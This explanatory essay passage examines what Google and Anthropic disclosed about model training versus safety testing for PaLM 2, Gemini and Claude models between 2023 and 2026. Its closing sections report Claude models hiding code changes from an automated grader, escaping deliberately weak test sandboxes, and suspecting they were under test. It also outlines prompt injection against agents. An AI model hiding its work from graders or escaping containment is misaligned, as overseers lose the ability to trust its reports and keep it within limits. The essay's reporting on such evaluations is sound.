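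Let N be the number of parameters in the largest PaLM 2, and D the number of tokens it processed in training. By the usual rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × N × D, so Google's statement means that:

N × D > 540 billion × 780 billion

If PaLM 2 were half the size of PaLM, for example, Google would have had to train it on more than 1.56 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for PaLM. This estimate assumes that all of PaLM 2's parameters are active for every token, as they were in PaLM.

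The inequality sets no upper limit, but Google also said that it had used compute-optimal scaling, the approach behind DeepMind's Chinchilla guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. If Google used that ratio, D = 20N, and N must be more than about 145 billion to satisfy the inequality. N must also be below PaLM's 540 billion. Training compute would then be between 2.5 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

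The top of that range is 14 times the bottom, so a rival would not have learned much from the estimate. The method was also already public. DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, had published the Chinchilla result on compute-optimal scaling the year before Google's launch material described such scaling as a "new technique".

### The figures from internal documents

Six days after the launch, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported, citing internal documents, that PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters and that Google trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google's report had omitted both numbers. A Google spokesperson declined to comment.

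The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

By these figures, PaLM 2 used 2.9 times PaLM's training compute and had 63% of its parameters, which fits Google's public statement that PaLM 2 was smaller but used more compute. The figures also fit Google's statement that the new dataset was significantly larger, since 3.6 trillion tokens is 4.6 times PaLM's 780 billion.

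CNBC's figures fit a model that is smaller than PaLM and took more compute to train, but so would many wrong figures, such as 450 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The better reason to trust CNBC's figures is that its reporter saw them in company documents, whereas the figures for GPT-4 came from unnamed people and a leaked summary. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for PaLM 2 as "likely" and its estimate for GPT-4 as "speculative".

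CNBC did not say which version of PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters, though it was presumably the largest. The 3.6 trillion figure could be either the number of tokens in the dataset or the number the model processed, which can differ a great deal, as they did for GPT-3. CNBC's article also gives 1.5 trillion training tokens for LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion for the largest LaMDA. The documents may have given the size of LaMDA's dataset, which would explain the difference. In that case, the PaLM 2 figure might be a dataset size too.

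Google has said publicly that PaLM 2 used more training compute than PaLM. With 340 billion parameters, it must have processed at least 1.24 trillion tokens to do so. If it processed no more than 3.6 trillion, its training compute was between 2.5 × 10^24 and 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

CNBC's figures give PaLM 2 nearly 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.4 for PaLM. Google had moved towards smaller models and more text but had not reached DeepMind's ratio. It may have found that a different ratio suited its own data and design.

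Secrecy can also distort comparisons between models. CNBC called PaLM 2 more powerful than any existing model "based on public disclosures", and listed the number of training tokens for Meta's LLaMA and for GPT-3. It could not include GPT-4's because OpenAI had not published the number. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly three times the training compute implied for PaLM 2, so GPT-4 would probably have ranked first by that measure.

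### The reasons for withholding the details

CNBC reported that Google and OpenAI both cited competition as their reason for withholding model details. The article paraphrases this explanation and does not name anyone at Google who gave it. It does not mention safety, the other reason OpenAI gave.

At the press briefing, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google DeepMind, argued that larger models are not always better and that parameter count "is not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities of models". He said people should judge models by using them. Altman had made a similar point about parameter counts a month earlier.

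PaLM 2 supports Ghahramani's claim, since it outperformed a larger model. But if the parameter count is misleading by itself, Google could have published it with the token count and training compute, as it did for PaLM. Google also treated size as important when it suited the company, advertising PaLM 2 as smaller than its predecessor and therefore faster and cheaper to run.

Competition is a more convincing reason for withholding details, especially the data mixture. Paige Bailey, PaLM 2's lead product manager, explained in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Google's PaLM-2 with Paige Bailey*) that developers have to anticipate what users will ask and put data that answers those questions into the first phase of training. Google could learn from dozens of its products what people wanted, and a detailed breakdown of the mixture would have given rivals some of that knowledge.

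Bailey called the project's share of Google's computing power "very significant" and said that many teams at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had to agree to it. She gave no figures. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had not expected any and had asked for the story of the project "not into super specifics, obviously". Bailey also said that part of her job was to keep questions from Google's own tests out of the training data, but outsiders could not check this, as with GPT-4.

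### Google's publication rules before and after GPT-4

Google's leaders were already reconsidering how much research to publish before the GPT-4 report appeared, so Google was not necessarily imitating OpenAI when it later withheld model details. In January 2023, two months before that report, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that the company had to start thinking about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read others' research without contributing any. He suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings openly.

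Hassabis also said that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether it would be wrong to publish the Chinchilla research, out of concern that less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it partly because others already knew about the effect. DeepMind was weighing the risk of publishing a training method about a year before OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, whereas Sutskever's safety argument in The Verge was about open-sourcing extremely powerful AI.

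Google also changed its rules for research papers in early 2023. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Google researchers could now publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Google had become concerned that its published research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Engström (2023), on the Swedish technology site Feber, wrote that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, introduced the rule. Both accounts depend on a Washington Post report and its sources.

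Engström's article appeared on May 5, so the rule was in place before the PaLM 2 report. Fox Business dates the change only to "earlier this year", so it may have come before or after GPT-4's launch on March 14. But the reported motive was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, so even before the GPT-4 report, Google could see that a rival was benefiting from its papers.

The rule Fox Business describes only required products to come before papers, so it does not fully explain what Google left out of the PaLM 2 report. Google could have included the parameter count without breaking the rule, because it announced more than 25 products and features using PaLM 2 on the day it published the report. Both the rule and the omissions would make sense if Google wanted to keep useful information from competitors.

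Other evidence points to changes within Google before March. CNBC reported that El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior scientist at Google Research, resigned in February over the company's lack of transparency. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a researcher who worked at Google in 2022 recalls that the company switched off the original PaLM late that year to free resources for PaLM 2. This shows that Google had committed to PaLM 2 before GPT-4 came out, but the company could have decided to remove the numbers from the report at any time up to the launch.

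Google had restricted its researchers before, but to protect its reputation. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes a new review for papers on sensitive topics, such as face analysis and categorising people by race or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The review did not stop Google from publishing PaLM's size and token count in 2022.

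Competition after ChatGPT most likely led both Google and OpenAI to withhold details of their models. OpenAI's example may also have made Google's decision easier, since Google would not be the first large laboratory to leave out the parameter count. No one at Google has publicly given that as a reason.

Google continued to restrict what it published after the PaLM 2 launch. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that in 2025 former and current DeepMind researchers complained to the Financial Times about tighter controls on publishing, and one called being unable to publish "a career killer". DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group.

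In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that Hassabis saw a pullback in open research as one of the things limiting how fast AI can advance, along with shortages of components such as memory chips. He thought the slower pace might be good, because there was still a lot to think through before AGI arrived. If he is right that withholding research slows the field, that supports the safety case for secrecy, even where a company's motive is commercial.

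## Google's Gemini reports and model cards

In December 2023, seven months after PaLM 2, Google released Gemini, a family of models that take in text, images, audio and video. The technical report, Google's *Gemini* (2023), explains at length how the company kept a very large training run going, but doesn't give the size of the two main models, the number of training tokens or the training compute. Google had told readers of the PaLM 2 report that it was withholding details, but it left them out of the Gemini report's sections on architecture, hardware and data without comment.

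### What Google disclosed about Gemini 1.0

Gemini 1.0 comes in three sizes, called Ultra, Pro and Nano. All are Transformer decoders, which generate output one token at a time, and they can take in 32,768 tokens at once, as many as the larger version of GPT-4. Google used efficient forms of attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, but named only multi-query attention. In this form, parallel parts of the attention mechanism share one set of stored values, which saves memory. Google mentioned other improvements to the architecture without identifying them, and did not give the number of layers or their width.

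Google's first Gemini report gives parameter counts only for the smallest models, Nano-1 (1.8 billion) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). Both run on users' own devices, where memory is limited. Google stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the models take up about 0.9 and 1.6 gigabytes. Device makers need to know how much memory the models need, and anyone with a copy of a model file could estimate its parameter count anyway. Outsiders have no such files for Ultra and Pro, which run on Google's servers.

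Google trained the Gemini family on two types of its own chips, TPU v4 and TPU v5e. It trained Ultra on a "large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centres. The chips are grouped into SuperPods of 4,096, each with an optical switch that can rearrange the connections between blocks of 64 chips in about ten seconds. Google kept a few blocks in each pod as spares. It split the model across the chips in each pod and gave each pod different batches of training data.

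In a system this large, machines fail often. Developers usually save the model's state to disk at intervals and return to the last save after a failure. Google instead kept several copies of the state in the machines' memory and restarted from an intact one. This helped raise goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, from 85% to 97%. A run that takes 100 days at 97% would take 114 days at 85%.

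Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers, which can damage a model before anyone notices. Google expected such "silent data corruption" to affect training every week or two. It made its training system deterministic, so engineers could repeat a step exactly and find the machine that had miscalculated it.

These passages would help a rival about to train on thousands of chips, so Google did not withhold everything of competitive value. But many of the techniques depend on Google's own chips, switches and software, so a laboratory using Nvidia hardware could not simply copy them. Google also rents out TPUs, which gives it a commercial reason to show that they work at this scale.

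These details aren't enough to calculate the training compute. A reader can look up the chips' peak speed but not their utilisation. Goodput doesn't measure utilisation, because chips can spend part of a useful step waiting for data. Google combined SuperPods in several data centres, so it must have used at least two, or roughly 8,000 chips including spares. It didn't give a maximum number of chips or say how long Ultra took to train. Pro took "a matter of weeks" and a fraction of Ultra's resources.

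Gemini's training data consisted of web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. Google filtered out low-quality and harmful content, chose the data mixture by experimenting on smaller models, and gave more weight to "domain-relevant" data towards the end of training. It did not publish the mixture or name the domains.

### A method without its result

Google did explain how it chose the number of training tokens. For the largest models, it followed the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla guideline. With 20 tokens for each of a model's N parameters, the rule of thumb for training compute becomes:

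training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Google's description relates the model's size to its training compute but gives neither, so a reader who doesn't know the size can't calculate the compute. The description fits a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It also fits one with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 25 times as much compute.

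The compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues found it by training many small models and fitting curves to the results. Repeating the procedure with a different architecture, and with images and audio in the data, could give a different ratio. Google had also described PaLM 2 as compute-optimal, yet the figures CNBC reported for it work out to nearly 11 tokens per parameter.

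Google trained the smaller models on "significantly more tokens" than this approach recommends, so for the Nano models, whose sizes are known, the guideline gives only a minimum. At 20 tokens per parameter, Nano-2 would have had 65 billion training tokens, but Google didn't indicate how much higher the true number is. The guideline does apply to Ultra, but readers can't use it to calculate the number of training tokens because Google didn't disclose the model's size.

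Google compared PaLM 2's training compute with that of PaLM, whose figures were public, so readers could at least set a lower limit for PaLM 2. In the Gemini report, Google described Ultra's training as a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2. Readers can calculate very little from this comparison because Google had never published PaLM 2's compute.

### The MMLU comparison

Google's best-known claim for Gemini Ultra was that it beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Ultra scored 90.04%, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 and the 89.8% that the test's creators estimated for experts. But Google had prompted Ultra differently from how OpenAI had prompted GPT-4.

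OpenAI got its figure by showing the model five sample questions with answers and then asking for one answer. For Ultra's headline score, Google had the model reason through each question 32 times. If enough attempts agreed, Google accepted the shared answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using part of the test reserved for tuning.

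Google's results table includes both methods for both models:

| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, with a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 scores 2.7 points higher than Gemini Ultra with the first method and lower by about the same margin with the second. Either comparison is fair by itself, but Google's text compared Ultra's 90.04% from the second method with GPT-4's 86.4% from the first, so part of the gap comes from the prompting. The second method raised Ultra's score by more than 6 points and GPT-4's by less than one. It also requires more than 30 times as many answers per question.

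Google did run GPT-4 through the second method itself and published the result, along with its own model's less flattering score under the first method, so readers who checked the table could correct the headline. The text is less accurate on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. It compares Ultra's 94.4% to a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique", but the table lists a majority vote over 32 answers for Ultra and five worked examples for GPT-4.

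The most informative test result concerns contamination. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 95.3%. Google then trained Ultra for another hundred steps on website extracts that matched the benchmark's practice questions, and its score rose to 96.0%. The second test's prompt included one sample question instead of ten, so the extra training may not account for the whole gain. Still, a small amount of matching text apparently raised the score by several points, so a model's lead on this test could come from what happened to be in its training data.

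### Gemini 1.5 and 2.5

In 2024, Google published another long technical report, this one more than 90 pages, for Gemini 1.5. The two main models, Pro and Flash, could take in a million tokens, about 30 times as many as Gemini 1.0. Both had a knowledge cutoff of November 2023. Google trained the smaller models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

The next report, Google's *Gemini 2.5*, is dated June 17, 2025, and has more than 40 pages. It also covers Gemini 2.0. Google described the 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts, but its description of the architecture doesn't give their total size or the number of parameters active for each token.

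The passage on distillation omits a number in the same way. In ordinary distillation, the small model learns from the probability that the large model gives to every possible next token, which takes a lot of storage. Google kept only k of these probabilities at each position, which still multiplied storage and data traffic by k, but it did not give the value of k.

Google was as open about hardware as it had been with Gemini 1.0. It trained the family on TPU v5p chips, using several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. That means at least 17,920 chips, though Google again gave no upper limit. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Engineers had previously waited ten minutes or more for replacement machines, but the system now continued with fewer chips and lost only tens of seconds. Training ran at about 97% of its normal speed while a failed group of chips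 recovered.

According to the report, the chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. Engineers replayed about 0.25% of the steps because they suspected silent data corruption, and 6% of those replays, or about one step in 6,700 overall, involved a real hardware fault. Another 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks made while fixing problems with the model. This suggests that the run spent about 89% of its time (93.4% × 95.5%) on useful new steps. The figure for Gemini 1.0 was 97%, though Google may have counted differently then.

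A reader can therefore calculate the run's efficiency to within a few percent, but can't tell whether it used 10^25 FLOP or ten times that. OpenAI had used fractions in the same way in the GPT-4 report.

Google was vaguer about data and post-training. It gave the cut-off dates, June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 and January 2025 for 2.5, and said it had added more code and improved its filters. It had also used more compute for reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason at length before answering, but it didn't say how much more. By 2025 this had become an important omission, because model size and token count no longer accounted for all of the training.

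### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025, but published no information about safety testing with it, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a model card because it considered the release experimental.

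Fortune (2025) reported six days later that critics believed Google had broken two public commitments, one made at the White House in July 2023 and the other at an international AI summit in 2024.

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google set out a policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family. The report on the 2.5 family would come after the models became generally available, and separate reports would cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

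Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model card "meager" and found its lateness and lack of detail worrying. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The technical report came out twelve weeks after the public first got access to the model, and Google updated the card on June 27.

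In late August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, to Demis Hassabis. They accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its international commitments. TIME reported that one signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote in an accompanying statement that treating such commitments as optional risked a dangerous race. The signatories asked Google to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations of future models and, according to Fortune (2025), to define clearly what counts as deployment.

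Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This doesn't answer the complaint about timing. Anyone could use the model for three weeks before the card appeared, and users face the same risks whether or not a developer calls its model experimental. But the charge that Google broke a promise is weaker than the charge of poor practice, because the companies' promise to report publicly on what their models could do set no deadline.

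The dispute was about safety tests. The reported demands did not include parameter counts, training compute or data sources, although Google had withheld these for two years by then.

### Model cards take over

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) distinguishes model cards from technical reports. Model cards give "essential information", such as known limitations and safety performance. Technical reports resemble academic papers and describe "capabilities, limitations and performance benchmarks". Neither definition includes how Google made the model.

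For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google published a model card of eight numbered pages and a separate report on severe risks. The table shows how the main documents changed:

| Model | Document | Hardware | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | Technical report, 2023 | TPU v4 and v5e; pods of 4,096 chips | Kinds of text and media |
| Gemini 2.5 | Technical report, June 2025 | TPU v5p; pods of 8,960 chips | Kinds of text and media; cut-off dates |
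| Gemini 3 Pro | Model card, November 2025 | TPUs, type not given | Kinds of text and media; types of source; cut-off date |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Model card and safety report, October 2026 | TPUs | A range of sources; cut-off date |

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states at the start that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, and it does give more information about data. Google listed public datasets, web pages collected by its crawlers, licensed material, data from users of its products, material from its business operations and staff, and AI-generated text or media. The dataset section of the Gemini 2.5 report mentions neither user data nor AI-generated data. As before, Google gave no quantities or shares for these sources.

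The Gemini 3 Pro card contains much less about hardware than the earlier reports. Instead of details about pods and failure rates, it has a general paragraph on why TPUs are faster than ordinary processors, nearly identical to one in the earlier *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card. Its description of the architecture, a sparse mixture of experts, is almost word for word the one in the Gemini 2.5 report. Google added that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modified version of an earlier model, so it could differ from Gemini 2.5 in size and design despite the shared wording.

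Cards for later Gemini models are even shorter on these points. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture and data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* likewise refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

One reason is probably the pace of releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards dated between February and November 2026, including those for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on July 21, August 13 and September 2. Google could hardly write a long paper for each of these, and a small update may well have the same architecture as the model before it. But the pace doesn't explain why the cards leave out the parameter count, which would take one line.

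Google does publish parameter counts for Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models. The 17-page Gemma 4 technical report gives sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. Anyone who downloads a Gemma model can count its parameters, so Google would gain nothing by withholding the counts.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. At first only selected cybersecurity specialists could use it, because Google worried that criminals might misuse its ability to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The article gives the price per token and an output limit of a million tokens, up from 64,000. Customers need such figures, and Google has always been willing to publish them.

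Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google had opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13, the same date as the model card. Google published the card on time if deployment means general release, but 13 days late if it means the first use by outsiders. The British legislators' question about the definition therefore still matters.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi reports that the model card is 14 pages long and the accompanying safety report is 217. His summary of the card covers training on TPUs, the usual variety of data sources and a cut-off date of March 2026, but includes no parameter count, token count or compute figure.

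Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training in less than two pages (pp. 8–9). Most of the rest covers tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and the risk of people losing control of the model. The Gemini 3 Pro model card had summarised the same kind of testing in a one-page table, which showed, for example, that the model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer one.

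Google concluded that Argon, without safeguards, might be approaching the point where it could significantly help people plan serious cyberattacks or find dangerous biological information. Google said it had expanded its reporting because handling such risks responsibly requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

Zvi welcomed the length of the safety report but often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also found the description of the safeguards vague, which he put down to trade secrets. He noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Readers have to check what Google is comparing before relying on the result, as they did with MMLU in 2023.

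Between 2023 and 2026, Google came to publish far more about its safety testing while cutting its account of training to a few standard paragraphs. Legislators, journalists and campaigners had pressed it for safety information but hardly ever for training details. That pressure may explain why the safety reports grew, but not why Google stopped describing its hardware, which it had done voluntarily in 2023 and 2025. Google has not explained why the later cards omit those details.

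## Anthropic's Claude model cards and system cards

Anthropic has never published the figures for its Claude models that Google used to publish for its own. When OpenAI released the GPT-4 report, Anthropic already had a policy of not publishing its research on model capabilities. Its documents on new models have since grown to hundreds of pages, but each still has only about a page on how Anthropic built the model.

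### A policy from before GPT-4

On March 8, 2023, six days before the release of GPT-4, Anthropic explained its approach to publishing in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It divided its research into work that makes models more capable, work on training them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and work on checking whether that training succeeds. The first kind, capabilities research, included making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic generally did not publish this research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". By this definition, much of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, such as the architecture and training method, would count as capabilities research.

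Anthropic had also held back a whole model, the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research. By March 2023 it had begun to offer Claude to customers, reasoning that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

Anthropic made its choice before OpenAI did and gave a different reason, so it was not following OpenAI's example. Sutskever said that competition came first and safety would matter later, whereas Anthropic mentioned only safety. There is some evidence that Anthropic meant this, because it published research on training models to behave well even though it described those techniques as often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable", and a company worried only about its rivals would have had a reason to keep them secret.

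A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* objected that Anthropic seemed to have released Claude while it was still ahead of other public models. The commenter feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI progress by racing each other. This is a fair criticism, since a successful product can draw money and competitors into the field even if its maker never publishes a method. Anthropic had argued in the post that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models because some safety problems may appear only in them, but this reason for building such models doesn't justify selling them.

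Anthropic was also well placed to guess what its rivals were hiding, because members of its founding team had led the work on GPT-3. In a footnote, it guessed, without giving details, that the best models of 2023 had used about 50 times as much training compute as GPT-3. That would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, not far from the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI later estimated for GPT-4. If Anthropic could get this close before GPT-4 was released, OpenAI can't have gained much by hiding the figure from it.

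Anthropic launched Claude on March 14, the same day as GPT-4, and Claude received somewhat less attention as a result, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*. The launch post, *Introducing Claude* (2023), consists mostly of praise from business customers. Anthropic offered two versions and described the smaller one, Claude Instant, only as lighter, cheaper and much faster. It did not give either version's size, data sources, hardware, compute or test scores. OpenAI disclosed far more about GPT-4 that day. Falcon's complaint about the GPT-4 report would not apply to Anthropic's post, however, because the post is clearly not a research paper.

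Outsiders knew more about Anthropic's older 52-billion-parameter research model, whose token count was also public, than about Claude.

### The Claude 2 and Claude 3 model cards

Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023 and promised one with every later release. It wrote in *Model reporting and information sharing* that such disclosures allow "oversight into a model's development and suitability for a particular use". The cards have been much more useful for judging suitability than for overseeing development.

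According to DailyAI, Anthropic trained Claude 2 on data up to early 2023 from websites, users, and datasets licensed from other companies. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, notes in its risk profile *Anthropic Claude* that Anthropic's public documents don't give enough detail to work out which training texts were under copyright.

Anthropic published an appendix for Claude 2.1 instead of a new card because the release had no new base model. In the appendix, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude 2 to take in 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, although it had offered customers only half that at launch. It also warned that the model sometimes missed information in the middle of a long text.

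The card for Claude 3, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, came out in March 2024. The table compares it with the list of items that OpenAI withheld a year earlier:

| Item | What the Claude 3 card contains |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Accepts text and images; writes one token at a time |
| Size | Nothing |
| Hardware | Amazon's and Google's cloud services; names of the main software; no chip type or number of chips |
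| Training compute | Nothing |
| Dataset construction | Public web pages up to August 2023, data from other companies, paid contractors and Anthropic itself; duplicates removed; no token count or shares |
| Training method | Word prediction, human feedback and Constitutional AI |

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic uses a written list of principles to guide the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Some principles come from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For Claude 3, Anthropic added one on respect for people with disabilities, which came from a project to gather the public's views. It had published most of the other principles in May 2023.

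Anthropic disclosed more about post-training than about any other part of Claude 3's development, as OpenAI had with GPT-4. Anthropic did so because its policy is to publish research on good behaviour and keep capabilities research private. The Claude 3 model card refers readers to Anthropic's research papers for more on training, but these papers describe methods in general and don't show how Anthropic applied them to a particular model.

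The card also has short passages on labour and the environment, two topics Luccioni had found missing from the GPT-4 report. Data workers chose between replies, graded them and tried to provoke harmful ones. Anthropic bought carbon credits to offset its emissions. Anthropic did not report how many people did the data work, what they earned or how much carbon the training emitted.

Anthropic gave much more exact details about its tests. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, varied a lot between runs, so Anthropic ran the test ten times, shuffling the answer options each time, and reported the average. The largest model, Opus, got 50.4%, while experts in the relevant fields score 60% to 80%. The results table also gives the prompting method for most scores, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version of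 GPT-4.

### Longer cards with a page on training

By 2025, Anthropic was calling these documents system cards, the name OpenAI had used for its account of GPT-4's risks. The Claude 4 card has nearly the same paragraph on training data as the Claude 3 card, with a new cut-off date of March 2025.

Readers can at least follow how Anthropic's use of user data in training changed. Claude 2's training data included some user data. Anthropic excluded all user and customer prompts and outputs from Claude 3's training data. For Claude 4, it used data from users who had opted in. For Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026, it used data that users had explicitly permitted it to use and data they had submitted with feedback or bug reports.

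Anthropic has also stopped giving some details on the Transparency Hub, the website where it summarises its system cards. In July 2025, it gave Claude 4's cut-off date there and listed the model's post-training methods, including human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) gave no cut-off dates for its three 5.5 models. Under the heading "Model architecture and training methodology", it wrote that each model was pretrained on "large, diverse datasets" and then went through "substantial post-training" to match the values in Claude's constitution. The entry is identical for all three models except for the name, and doesn't mention an architecture.

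The next table compares the space that Anthropic gave to how it built a model with the space for tests, risks and safeguards.

| Document | Data and training | Tests, risks and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 model card, March 2024 | Parts of the first three pages | Test results from page 5 onwards |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | Starts on page 11 and ends by page 12 | Separate assessments of severe risks, cybersecurity, alignment and welfare |
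| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, June 2026 | One section of the introduction | Most of a 319-page document |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 summary on the Hub, October 2026 | About 110 words | More than 1,000 words |

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic moved on to crowd workers one page after the training section begins. The rest of the card includes tests for abilities that could cause catastrophes, tests of hacking skills, and an alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour that Anthropic did not intend. It also includes a welfare assessment, which considers whether the model might have interests that matter. Anthropic judged the model too capable for general release, so most readers of the card would not be able to use the model.

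Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the public. The system card is 319 pages long, according to the blogger Zvi's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the training section, Anthropic described the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, according to a copy of *Claude Fable 5*. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

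The next card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi covered the training section of that version's card in one sentence, finding "no meaningful differences" from earlier cards.

The long sections on behaviour also report findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In the June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat website. A company building a counselling service on the model would need to know this, because its service would not get those instructions automatically. In the September card, Anthropic revised its estimate of the risk that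 the model would cause a catastrophe by acting in unintended ways. It raised the estimate from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic includes some facts about training in these sections because it needs them to explain a fault. On the Hub, for example, it disclosed that Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader during some training exercises. Anthropic then tested whether Sonnet 5.5 would report making such changes when asked to summarise the work, and the model did so 96.2% of the time.

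### What readers can do with the results

Customers can use many of the findings without knowing how a model was built. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping an AI agent will obey them. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan made with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. An attacker had a 7.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. The chance was 0.2% for coding but 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen.

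A business can reasonably conclude that the model is fairly safe for reading unfamiliar code but should not browse unfamiliar websites unsupervised while it has access to company accounts. Knowing the model's parameter count or training compute would not change that conclusion.

Another result is harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put a model in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep software away from other systems. Most tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

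This looks like a large improvement. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It would help to know whether Anthropic trained the new model on similar scenarios. If so, the model may have learned to recognise this kind of test instead of learning to respect limits in general.

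One of the most important claims about Mythos 5.2 is impossible to judge without model details. Anthropic tracks its models' abilities with an index that combines many tests. It had previously explained a sharp rise in the index as a one-time jump. In the 5.2 card, it wrote that a "change of slope" now fits the scores better, meaning its models are improving faster than before.

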